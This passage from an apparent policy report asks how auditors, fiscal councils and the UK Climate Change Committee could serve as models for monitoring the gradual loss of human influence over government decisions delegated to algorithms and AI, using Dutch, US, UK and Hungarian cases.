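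The ESRB has had slower results. It warned Austria about its housing market in 2016 and published a formal recommendation in early 2022. Austria introduced binding limits on mortgages that August, almost six years after the warning, and let them expire in 2025. Austrian officials had their own concerns, so the recommendation may have added pressure without being decisive. Still, the sequence is consistent with recommendations having more effect than warnings.

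Even a body with strong powers can be cautious in areas it does not control. In 2018 the FPC drew attention to the risks from leveraged investment outside the banks, including by pension funds, and called for better monitoring. Four years later, British government bond prices fell sharply. Funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to these bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop this cycle. The FPC recommended a minimum standard of resilience for the funds only after the crisis, and the pensions regulator then issued guidance. A slow loss of human influence might never cause a crisis that prompts this kind of response.

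## Can public auditors check how much governments have handed to AI?

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an independent body that checks how the government spends public money and reports to parliament. Public auditors can usually go into a government office, read its files and question its staff, whereas financial authorities mostly work with figures that firms report to them. The Dutch, American and British audit institutions have all examined their governments' use of AI, and the Dutch one has tested individual systems.

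### Access to files and staff

Public auditors can demand government records because a ministry that chose which ones to show could hide its mistakes. British law entitles the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) to any document he reasonably needs for an audit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can sue a federal agency that withholds records. Slides from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI* (2024) describe the court as an independent High Council of State with special audit powers. Unlike the EU AI Office, public auditors can question a ministry about the AI it uses.

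The heads of these bodies are also harder to remove than chief statisticians. Members of the Dutch court hold office until they retire. The head of the GAO serves for 15 years, and a president cannot simply dismiss him. Budgets are less secure. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

### How the Dutch court audited nine algorithms

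In May 2022 the Dutch court published its audit of nine algorithms. It defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that a computer follows automatically, so the audit covered simple rules as well as AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) ("Algorithms tested") describes the process:

1. **Inventory.** The court started from a list it had compiled for a report in 2021, when ministries supplied dozens of algorithms on request, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. It added cases from researchers, the national ombudsman and the press.
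2. **Selection.** It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies.
3. **Criteria.** It used its own framework, which covers governance, data and models, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy, run through all four.
4. **Testing.** Auditors inspected the models, answered the framework's questions about each one and scored the risk that remained after the organisation's safeguards.
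5. **Finding.** An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one key element.
6. **Recommendation and follow-up.** The court sent its advice to ministers and both houses of parliament, and promised to track progress.

| What the algorithm did | Role | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed medical fitness to drive | Made some decisions | Passed | |
| Matched traffic fines to addresses | Supported staff | Passed | |
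| Flagged welfare payments for checks | Supported staff | Passed | |
| Assessed housing benefit claims | Made some decisions | Failed | IT management |
| Assessed state pension claims | Made some decisions | Failed | IT management |
| Assessed COVID-19 aid for businesses | Made some decisions | Failed | IT management |
| Checked passport photos | Supported staff | Failed | Several |
| Forecast where crime would occur | Supported police | Failed | Several |
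| Searched for earlier registrations of migrants | Supported staff | Failed | Several |

The court warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government from these results, because it had deliberately looked for risky cases.

The selection also left out the country's most notorious example, a risk model that the benefits department used from 2013 to 2020 to pick claims for manual checks. The data protection authority later found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The tax authorities' treatment of childcare benefit claimants, including their use of algorithms, became a scandal that brought down the government in 2021 (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). The court had initially chosen to audit the model but dropped it because it was no longer in use.

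### Could officials and citizens overrule the software?

Four of the nine algorithms made decisions, and all four used fairly simple rules. They could approve applications that met every condition, but could not reject any. All other applications went to an official.

The court studied the COVID-19 aid scheme most closely. If the software rated an application as low-risk, it approved the payment without human involvement, and the business had its money within five days. Otherwise, an official received the application with a note from the software about missing or contradictory information. The official reviewed the whole application, could ask the business for more evidence, and decided whether to pay.

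Under this arrangement, the official had both information and authority. The report does not include how long officials had for each file, how often they disagreed with the software's warnings or how many rejected businesses successfully objected. The agency had also not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so the court could not tell whether the right applications had succeeded.

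Applicants to all four systems could find out the reasoning behind a decision and object to it. That is good evidence that they had a way to challenge decisions, but weaker evidence that it worked. If 10,000 people lose a benefit and 20 object, the rest may accept the decision, or they may not understand the letter explaining it.

The audit framework gives this subject little weight. The court's summary of results lists 12 key elements, such as privacy assessments, access controls and backups, but the ability of staff to overrule the algorithm is not among them. An algorithm could therefore pass even if officials approved everything it proposed, as long as the organisation had good documentation and secure computers.

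Some of the technical failures do bear on human influence. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its photo-checking software under a contract that did not clearly specify what the supplier had to deliver. The office could no longer check whether the software worked or which features of a photograph it used. If the software rejected one group's photographs more often, the office could not have noticed. Six of the nine organisations also did not know whether only authorised employees could change their algorithm. An unauthorised change to a benefit rule could affect thousands of claims before anyone found out who had made it.

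Even simple technology can be used on a large scale. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the automated rules in its benefits system calculated €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households. The court had audited only the rules for housing benefit.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021) raised the longer-term concern that officials will become further removed from the government's decisions about people as algorithms learn for themselves and become more complex. This is close to gradual disempowerment, but the court responded by demanding better algorithms, which would not by itself bring officials closer to the decisions.

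### The cost of switching an algorithm off

The 2022 audit has some evidence on whether an office can take work back from software, which a monitor would want to know. When the benefits department stopped using its risk model, it needed more people to check claims. A separate pilot at the Social Insurance Bank had flagged possible misuse of personal care budgets. The health minister halted it because a national version needed a change in the law. Halting the pilot left the organisations that grant the budgets with more manual work and fewer warnings.

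The court presents these as reasons not to abandon algorithms too quickly. They also show that taking work back from an algorithm can be costly, even a short time after handing it over. An auditor could ask every large agency how many extra staff it would need if it withdrew a system, and repeat the question in later audits. If the answer rose from 50 to 500 while the number of claims stayed the same, the agency would have become much more dependent on its software.

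### What the government did about the failures

The state secretary for digitisation responded quickly to the 2022 audit, asking whether the six algorithms that had failed it could stay in use until the organisations fixed the problems. The ministries' own information and privacy officers made that assessment. She concluded from their answers that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being, so all six could stay in use.

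Several organisations rejected some or all of the court's conclusions. The court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying and urged the responsible minister to make them address the risks, which it had no power to do itself. Two of its four recommendations, on contracts with suppliers and on IT controls, repeated its advice from January 2021.

### Counting AI systems in government

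The Netherlands Court of Audit's next large study, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), covered far more systems in less depth. The court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using and those they had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied and reported 433 systems in total.

| Status | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| In use | 120 |
| Experiment under way | 167 |
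| Ended | 141 |
| Unknown | 5 |

About a third of the 433 AI systems directly affected people or businesses. The largest group of these, 82 systems, helped with inspection and enforcement, for example by selecting whom to check for fraud. For 42 of the 120 systems in use, the organisation did not know whether the system met expectations. Officials who do not know this have little basis for deciding when to overrule a system.

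Organisations had no record of assessing the risks of 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial. They rated 30 of the 287 as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The court pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating, because high-risk systems must meet strict rules.

The court did not check the answers or make any judgements or recommendations. It also excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI tools that officials used on their own initiative. One organisation feared that it was unknowingly acquiring AI, like some firms in the business surveys.

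The definition of AI leaves an even larger gap. The court followed the AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and the court gives a decision tree for benefit claims as an example of an algorithm that is not AI. By this definition, the housing benefit software from the 2022 audit would not appear in the count, although it decides claims without an official. A decision is just as hard for a claimant to reverse whether a trained model or a fixed rule produced it. Dutch law offers no ready alternative definition, because no act defines an automated administrative decision, according to *Netherlands* (2026), a law journal's report on the country.

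The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has checked what federal agencies report about their use of AI. In December 2023 it found that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In July 2025 it reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI grew fastest, from 32 uses to 282. Some of this increase may reflect better record-keeping.

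Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023. It found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and that 70% were testing or planning uses. Like the figures from the business surveys, these don't show how much authority officials have kept.

### How complete are public registers?

Some governments publish registers of their algorithms, which could let outsiders without an auditor's powers track what governments delegate to AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit checked the 433 AI systems it had counted against the national algorithm register and found only 22 of them, or 5%, listed there. Many did not have to be registered because they were experiments or had little effect on the public, but government policy required organisations to register all AI systems with a significant impact by the end of 2025.

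The Dutch register had grown to 675 entries by January 2025, including algorithms that are not AI. In August the cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient and that this weakened oversight of high-risk uses, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). In March 2025 the House of Commons committee that examines the NAO's reports complained that Britain's register had only 33 entries.

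An incomplete register can produce a false trend. If a government has 200 AI systems that affect the public and registers 20 in the first year and 120 in the second, the published number rises sixfold even though nobody has delegated anything new. An auditor can correct for this by searching the contracts and computer systems of a sample of agencies and calculating what share of the AI systems found there is in the register.

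The EU is also setting up a database of high-risk AI systems. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* explains that this database mainly records products that companies supply, whereas Dutch registers list the algorithms an organisation uses in its work. The Dutch registers are more helpful for tracking human influence, because two agencies can buy the same product and give their staff very different powers to reject its advice.

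### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

The GAO publishes the share of its recommendations that agencies implement within four years. In recent years this share has been between 70% and 77%, which is below the target of 80% but high for a body that cannot order anyone to act. The figure covers every subject the GAO audits, so the rate for AI may be different.

The rate also counts all recommendations equally. Suppose an auditor gives a benefits office ten recommendations. Nine concern passwords, training and record-keeping, and the tenth is to hire enough reviewers to reconsider rejected claims. If the office carries out only the first nine, the auditor can report 90% success even though the office still has too few reviewers. An auditor can also raise the rate by recommending what agencies already intended to do. The GAO's 35 recommendations on AI in 2023 mostly asked agencies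 to complete their inventories and to issue guidance and plans, so agencies could follow all of them without changing what their software decides.

Even full implementation may not produce the intended result. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2026 report *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BZK, GF en PF* examined a programme to compensate people for earthquake damage in Groningen and strengthen their homes. The government had promised to treat residents more humanely and make the process easier. The court found progress on all 11 measures it examined, but residents' satisfaction with the agency strengthening their homes remained about 4.9 out of 10, and the minister had not said what score he was aiming for. An audit of human review could likewise check both whether an agency had hired reviewers and whether people then found it easier to get a wrong decision changed.

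### Suppliers, staff and time

Auditors' access is weakest where private companies do government work. The Dutch court could generally inspect the models it audited, but it could not inspect the features used by the passport photo software, because the identity office did not know them either. In the 2024 count, organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current AI systems and experiments from outside suppliers. Ministries could reduce the problem by including audit rights in their contracts, in line with the court's advice to record what a supplier must deliver and monitor it continuously. Audit rights in contracts would not help with banks or landlords that do no work for the government, since public auditors normally have no right to examine them.

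Audit offices also need people who can test software. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain wrote a shared guide to auditing machine learning, first published in 2020. It explains the risks at each stage, from the training data to everyday use, and suggests tests ranging from reading documents to rerunning a model. These tests also take time. If the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine systems a year, it would need more than 13 years to audit all 120 AI systems in use in 2024.

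The shortage is worse in Dutch local government, which uses most of the country's public-sector AI. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that only a few local audit offices investigated AI, and only occasionally. Rotterdam's audit office, one of the few, warned in 2021 that the city's algorithms for detecting welfare fraud could produce biased results.

The last difficulty is that auditors examine the past and rarely repeat their questions. The 2022 audit assessed how well nine organisations controlled their algorithms, while the 2024 study counted AI systems, so their results cannot be combined to show a trend. But the court examines ministries' accounts every year, and has for years included their IT controls in that work. That annual audit could include a few fixed questions about large decision systems, such as how many decisions officials changed, how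 many people objected and how many of those objections succeeded. The answers would provide the regular data that an indicator of human influence needs.

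## What do fiscal councils show about independent watchdogs?

A fiscal council is an independent public body that, unlike an auditor, checks budget plans and forecasts before parliament votes on them. The IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* lists 54 councils at the end of 2024. Economists have tried to measure whether councils change what governments do. The governments of Hungary and Britain have both tried to avoid this scrutiny. Hungary's government dismantled its council, and Britain's announced a major package of tax cuts without a forecast from its council.

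### Why governments have them

A government that wants to cut taxes before an election can make the plan look affordable by assuming strong growth. Suppose taxes bring in 40% of GDP, and the finance ministry forecasts a GDP of £1,020 billion but it turns out to be £1,000 billion. The ministry will have counted on £8 billion of revenue that never arrives. Voters may not notice the gap until after the election, or may never notice it.

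Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that many organisations publish growth forecasts, but the government has far more information than anyone else about its own budget. A fiscal council gives voters and legislators a second opinion, which makes it politically riskier for the government to mislead them. The council does not decide the budget, and Kopits (2011) argues in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* that an elected government cannot hand control of taxes and spending to an unelected body, as many governments have done with interest rates.

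### The British and American models

| | Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain | Congressional Budget Office (CBO), United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A committee of three, with terms of up to five years and two terms at most | One director, with a renewable four-year term |
| Who appoints | The chancellor, with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate |
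| Who can dismiss | The chancellor, with the same committee's consent | Either chamber of Congress |
| Who pays | The Treasury | Congress, in its annual spending laws |
| Access to data | A right to any government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations of it | Federal agencies must supply what the director needs, unless disclosure would be illegal |
| Limits on policy advice | May not examine alternatives to the government's policies | Compares options but recommends none |

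The OBR had 55 staff in March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). The OBR writes the government's official budget forecasts, whereas most councils comment on the finance ministry's forecasts.

Limits on policy advice help a council stay out of party politics. The OBR can estimate the cost of a tax cut but cannot tell the chancellor that a different one would do more good. Even with such limits, a reputation for impartiality takes time to earn. Kopits notes that the CBO, which opened in 1975, gained one only well into Jimmy Carter's presidency, once it had been as critical of his administration as of a Republican one.

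Parliament's Treasury Committee can veto appointments to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but it cannot make the chancellor nominate anyone. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to its budget forecast. The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, according to the committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

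### Do councils improve budgets?

Beetsma and colleagues combined the 2016 edition of the IMF dataset with forecasts that 27 EU governments had submitted under EU budget rules. For each country and year they calculated:

forecast error = forecast made the year before − estimate made the year after

A positive error means the government was too optimistic. The study then compared years when a country had a council with years when it did not, after removing changes common to all countries. It also allowed for public debt, the state of the economy and the strictness of budget rules.

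| Outcome | Estimated difference with a council | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about economic growth | 0.3 percentage points lower | No |
| Optimism about the primary balance (revenue minus spending, excluding interest) | 0.7% of GDP lower | No |
| Size of errors about the primary balance, in either direction | 1.1% of GDP smaller | At the 10% level |
| Compliance with deficit and spending rules | Better by 1.1% of GDP | At the 10% level |

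In an economy of €500 billion, 1.1% of GDP is €5.5 billion. The estimated improvement in accuracy is about two-thirds of the average error, so it would matter a great deal if real. But the 10% level is a lenient test, because if councils had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Beetsma and colleagues conclude that councils seem to eliminate optimism in budget forecasts, which goes further than their main test supports. The effect on optimism reached the 10% level only when they allowed for a two-year delay.

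A government that already wants sound budgets may also be more likely to create a council, which then gets credit for the government's own habits. The method compares each country with itself, which removes lasting differences, for example if Sweden has always been more cautious than Greece. It does not remove the effect of a change in attitude, such as when voters elect a government to restore order after a debt crisis and that government both creates a council and forecasts more carefully. To help separate the council's effect from the government's, Beetsma and colleagues looked for a factor that had influenced the creation of councils without otherwise affecting forecasts, but found none.

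EU law helps a little, because it pushed many governments to create councils they might not have chosen, but the sample was too small to show whether those councils performed differently from those that governments set up voluntarily. A modest benefit is therefore plausible but not established.

### How often do governments comply or explain?

The EU strengthened the position of fiscal councils in April 2024. Its revised rules on national budgets include a comply-or-explain provision for the councils' assessments, as Grevesmühl describes in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*.

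There seems to be no reliable EU-wide figure for how often governments comply or give their reasons. Some countries already required them to do one or the other before 2024, and Beetsma and colleagues called the experience mixed. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission knew little about whether countries applied the EU's budget requirements properly, according to *EU fiscal governance*. Austria's government replies regularly and publishes its statements, but it does so under a commitment it made itself, according to country tables from the Council of the EU. In Ireland, Italy and Spain, legislators have made limited use of their fiscal councils' work to hold ministers to account.

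A response rate would also be hard to interpret, because a finance ministry could score 100% by answering every assessment with a paragraph restating its own forecast. The explanation is useful only if legislators or journalists read it and press the minister on its weak points.

### Hungary dismantles its council

Hungary passed the law creating its fiscal council in November 2008, during a financial crisis, as part of an adjustment programme backed by the IMF and the EU. On paper the council had strong protection. Parliament had elected its three members unanimously to non-renewable nine-year terms. Public bodies had two weeks to supply any data the council needed, including confidential data. The council also had its own economists. When members of parliament proposed about 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget, the staff selected some 300 and calculated within three days that most broke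 a rule against adding to the deficit.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party took power in Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported that November that the country's Fiscal Council had criticised the new government's budget for not showing in enough detail how it had reached its main figures. Kopits, who chaired the council, recalls that it also considered the medium-term projections grossly optimistic. A Fidesz legislator proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of what it had requested. The government then abolished the council's staff, officially to save money, and replaced its members with an unpaid part-time chair, the central bank governor and the head of the state audit office.

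Kopits lost his post, so he is not a neutral witness. The Hungarian government's *The black holes of the 2010 budget* (2010) accused the council of overlooking serious flaws in the previous government's last budget. Even if that was true, abolishing its staff would have made such flaws harder to find.

The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch councils protested, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition. Investors also demanded higher interest on Hungarian debt, but the government was imposing new taxes on selected industries and absorbing private pension funds at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to its treatment of the council. The higher interest did not change the government's mind about the council. The government also tried to remove the central bank governor, but failed because an EU treaty protected him. The EU had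 no comparable rule for fiscal councils.

The council later gained a power its predecessor had lacked, a veto over budgets that broke Hungary's constitutional debt rule. It never used the veto, according to Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026). A new government abolished it in August 2026, arguing that an elected parliament should make the final decision on the budget. The weakened council did have some influence through its advice. In 2025 it warned that the government's emergency reserve was too small, and the government raised the reserve from 50 billion to 192 billion forints, according to Infostart's *Horváth Gábor* (2025).

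### Britain announces tax cuts without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the new British chancellor, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. He published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility with them, although it had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point before the Bank of England began its emergency purchases. By the end of October the government had reversed most of the tax cuts, and Kwarteng and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had left office.

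The missing forecast was only one cause of the fall in bond prices. The tax cuts were large, the government had not explained how it would pay for them, and interest rates were already rising around the world. Pension funds' borrowing then made the fall worse. But a forecast would have shown ministers and investors the likely effect on public debt, and the prospect of publishing it might have led Kwarteng to change the plan.

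A Labour government responded with the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must assess the measure anyway. The threshold is 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, or about £30 billion, according to the regulatory news site RegFollower. Emergency measures are exempt if the government expects them to end within two years. A chancellor can still announce tax cuts without a forecast, but the OBR's figures will follow.

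### What carries over to AI

Fiscal councils work with agreed accounting standards, and many can compare a budget with a numerical rule. There are no equivalent standards or rules for human influence over AI-run systems. Even budget rules can be short-lived. Hughes complained that eight chancellors since 2010 had set rules that did not last, according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*.

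The lack of a numerical rule may also have an advantage. Beetsma and colleagues found that stricter budget rules went with more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because governments wanted to appear to comply. If a law required people to review 20% of automated refusals, a ministry that was falling short could forecast every year that it would reach the target the next year. A monitor would need to check such forecasts before anyone attached penalties to the target.

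The pressure from bond markets is harder to replace. Investors sold British government bonds within days of Kwarteng's announcement, but a ministry that dismissed its last experienced caseworkers would probably see no reaction. Market pressure does not always protect a watchdog, as Hungary shows, but a monitor of human influence could not rely even on that. It would depend more on parliament, the press and its own legal protections, as statisticians do.

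A monitor could still check a government's predictions without an agreed measure of human influence. Suppose a benefits department plans to let software decide claims and expects 6,000 appeals a year, so it keeps 40 officials who can each hear 150. A monitor might examine similar systems and expect 12,000 appeals, which would require 80 officials. Parliament could question the plan before the other officials left. A year later, the monitor could compare both predictions with the actual number, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does each year with its own forecasts.

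The 2024 British law is also a useful model because it is triggered by the size of a measure, whether or not the measure is harmful. A similar law could require an assessment before any public body let software decide more than, for example, 100,000 cases a year. If the public body did not request an assessment, the monitor could start one itself. Officials might split a large system into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, so the law would have to count related systems together, as the British law does with combinations of measures.

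A right to information like the OBR's would work well for monitoring government departments, but, like an auditor's powers, it does not reach private companies' records. Requiring parliamentary consent to appointments and dismissals would also work, preferably with a deadline for nominating a successor. Funding need not be a major obstacle. The EU IFI Network (2021), an association of national fiscal councils, put the combined annual budget of the EU's councils at just over €45 million, less than Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. However, a government can cut such small budgets without much effect on anything except the watchdog.

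A ban on policy advice would be harder to apply to a monitor of AI-run systems than to the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR can avoid judging the government's goals because the government writes its own budget rules. A monitor that chose to count successful appeals, but not how long people waited for them, would be deciding which kinds of influence matter. Parliament could reduce this problem by setting the questions in law, such as how many automated decisions people got changed. The monitor would report the answers without recommending a target.

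Beetsma and colleagues tested the statistical effects of several of these features separately, including legal independence and budget safeguards, and could not identify any that mattered more than the rest. The argument for giving a monitor its own staff and secure funding therefore rests largely on experiences like Hungary's. Hungary's law was also politically weak in a way that better drafting could not have fixed, since the main opposition party had not supported it and went on to win the next election.

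## Does a legal duty to respond turn reports into action?

A monitor could accurately measure a loss of human influence for years without anyone acting on it. Something similar happened to a British commission on child poverty and social mobility. When it started work in 2012, the law set binding poverty targets, but Parliament repealed them in 2016. The commission went on publishing reports, and in December 2017 its chair, Alan Milburn, and the other three members resigned together over the lack of progress.

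Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 offers more protection against this by combining an independent monitor with a binding target and a duty on the government to answer the monitor's reports.

### How the British model works

The Act commits Britain to reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament also sets carbon budgets, which are legal caps on emissions over five years, about 12 years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, monitors progress in a yearly cycle:

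1. Each summer the committee reports to Parliament on emissions and policies, and makes recommendations.
2. The government must give Parliament "a response to the points raised", normally by 15 October, under section 37 of the Act, in *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*.
3. Members of Parliament can question either side. In September 2026 they examined the committee's chief executive on that year's report, in a session listed as the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).
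4. Campaigners can ask the courts to decide whether ministers have met their duties under the Act.

Section 37 requires ministers to respond to the committee's points but doesn't require them to accept a recommendation or justify rejecting it, so the duty is weaker than the act-or-explain rule in finance. Ministers can also extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down. The UK government published *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) nine months after the June 2022 report it answers.

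A reply can also be prompt but contain little. In 2019 Chris Stark, chief executive of the Committee on Climate Change, said the government had "a plan for a plan" (*Committee comments on Government response to CCC’s 2019 Progress Report*, 2019).

### One recommendation, from report to outcome

British electricity bills include charges that pay for government policies, such as support for wind farms. These charges make electric heating less attractive than gas. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025) reached Parliament on 25 June 2025. Sustainability West Midlands' *Progress in reducing emissions* explains that the committee's highest-priority recommendation was to remove these charges from electricity prices.

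In September the energy department extended the deadline for a reply, using the UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025). The government replied on 29 October and included a table responding to the recommendations. The reply began by welcoming the report and quoting the committee's praise for the government's "bold policy decisions".

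The November Budget then took some policy costs off bills. But other factors outweighed this, and electricity was more expensive relative to gas in spring 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The committee rated the outcome "some but insufficient progress" and again put cheaper electricity at the top of its list.

One of the charges the government removed had funded a scheme that supported about a third of recent heat pump installations in existing homes. The committee warned that installations could fall significantly without a replacement. Ministers partly followed one recommendation in a way that set back another. They had also promised voters lower energy bills before the committee's report, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to its advice.

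### How often does advice lead to action?

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies, and classified each reply as accepting, rejecting or non-committal. The government answered 592 recommendations and accepted 23% of them, according to *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a climate research centre involved in the study.

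Hardly any of these were full acceptances. CAST puts full acceptances at 2% of the accepted recommendations, which would be about three. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* seems to apply the 2% to all the recommendations, which would be about 12.

Ministers were over four times more likely to accept advice on cutting emissions if it covered several sectors of the economy, and less likely to accept it if it included a numerical target or a deadline. They were nearly five times more likely to accept advice on adapting to climate change if the committee had given it before. CAST concludes that advisers should be persistent. But a monitor that wanted a high acceptance rate could also leave out numbers and deadlines, which would make it hard to check whether the government had done what it promised.

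Written acceptance is only a proxy for action, and the Tyndall Centre notes that future research would have to establish how far the government implemented what it accepted. The committee's own scores are better evidence. Of the 43 priority recommendations it made to the UK government in 2025, it found good progress a year later on eight, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17 and none on four. It was too early to judge the last one. Progress was therefore good or moderate on almost half, although the committee was assessing the response to its own advice.

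Governments rate their own progress more highly than their monitors do. In October 2023 ministers claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, mainly through existing commitments, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. That June, the committee had found credible plans for only a quarter of the legally required emissions cuts. Both figures could be accurate, because a ministry that has only started a consultation still counts as "partly acting".

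The committee also monitors the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, all of which have climate targets in law. It found good or moderate progress on 12 of its 16 recommendations in Wales but on only 4 of 18 in Northern Ireland. The comparison is rough because the recommendations differ, but it suggests that a government's willingness and ability to act matter a great deal even where legal arrangements are similar.

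Reports from the UK's Climate Change Committee reach politicians. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines every mention of the committee in UK parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's analysis, often to hold the government to account, and its influence grew over time. The study found little evidence that ministers used the analysis merely to justify decisions they had already made. But the main parties broadly agreed on climate policy during that decade, so the study can't show how well the committee's reputation would hold up if those parties seriously disagreed.

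### What the courts have enforced

In *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, Averchenkova (2018) warned that the government risked a court challenge if it did not follow the committee's advice more carefully. Campaigners have since won two important cases, drawing partly on the committee's assessments.

In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful. The minister who approved it had not seen how much each policy was expected to cut emissions. Officials had calculated that the policies would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, but the strategy presented to Parliament omitted the shortfall. The government wrote a new plan in 2023, which the court also ruled unlawful in May 2024. The minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full, without enough information about the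 risks.

Both rulings enforced duties to prepare policies that would meet the carbon budgets and to explain them to Parliament. Neither ruling depended on the duty to answer the committee.

The court could require ministers to write a better plan but could not choose their policies. The third plan appeared in October 2025. According to the Climate Change Committee, it projects slower cuts in emissions from road transport and buildings than the 2023 plan did, partly because the government had become less ambitious.

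### The same duty without a target

The committee also reports every two years on adaptation, meaning how well the country is preparing for floods, heatwaves and other effects of a changing climate. The government must answer those reports under the same section of the Act, but the Act sets no numerical target for adaptation. This makes it possible to compare the duty to respond with and without a binding target. CAST gives these results for the replies up to 2020:

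| | Cutting emissions | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target in the Act | Yes | No |
| Recommendations answered | 484 | 108 |
| Accepted, usually only in part | 22% | 27% |
| Non-committal reply | 31% | 24% |
| Rejected | 47% | 49% |

A binding target does not seem to make ministers more likely to accept individual recommendations. The comparison is crude, though, because the subjects and years differ and the committee may have recommended more difficult changes on emissions.

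The duty has produced replies on adaptation. In October 2025 the UK government (2025) published detailed responses to all 59 recommendations in the committee's latest adaptation report. A year later the House of Commons ESNZ Committee, which covers energy and climate policy, was still seriously concerned about the lack of progress and criticised the government for failing to act on recommendations it considered clear.

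The missing target matters more in court. In October 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge to the government's adaptation programme. Campaigners had argued that the programme's objectives were too vague, but the judge ruled that the Act did not require objectives as specific as they wanted. A court can check whether the cuts planned under a carbon budget add up to the required total, but adaptation has no such total.

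A binding target also influences what ministers put in their plans. On paper, the 2025 plan meets the fourth, fifth and sixth carbon budgets. It would cut emissions by 65% from 1990 levels by 2030, short of the 68% that Britain has pledged under the Paris Agreement. British courts don't enforce that pledge in the same way as the budgets. The difference suggests that legal force matters but doesn't prove it, because the fourth and fifth budgets are also easier to meet than the pledge.

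A plan can satisfy a target without being likely to work. The sixth carbon budget requires average cuts of 264 million tonnes a year from the committee's baseline. The committee judges that 101 million tonnes of these cuts depend on plans that are insufficient or carry significant risks, such as rapidly expanding the use of technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

The binding target also gives the committee's warnings more force, because the committee can say that a change would probably breach the target, not only that it is unwise. In November 2026 the committee's chair, Nigel Topping, wrote to the transport secretary about the rule that makes carmakers sell a rising share of electric vehicles. The industry wanted ministers to cut the required share for 2030 from 80% to as little as 50%. Topping warned that weakening the rule would probably make the UK miss its legal climate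 targets, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026).

### Governments can also change the target

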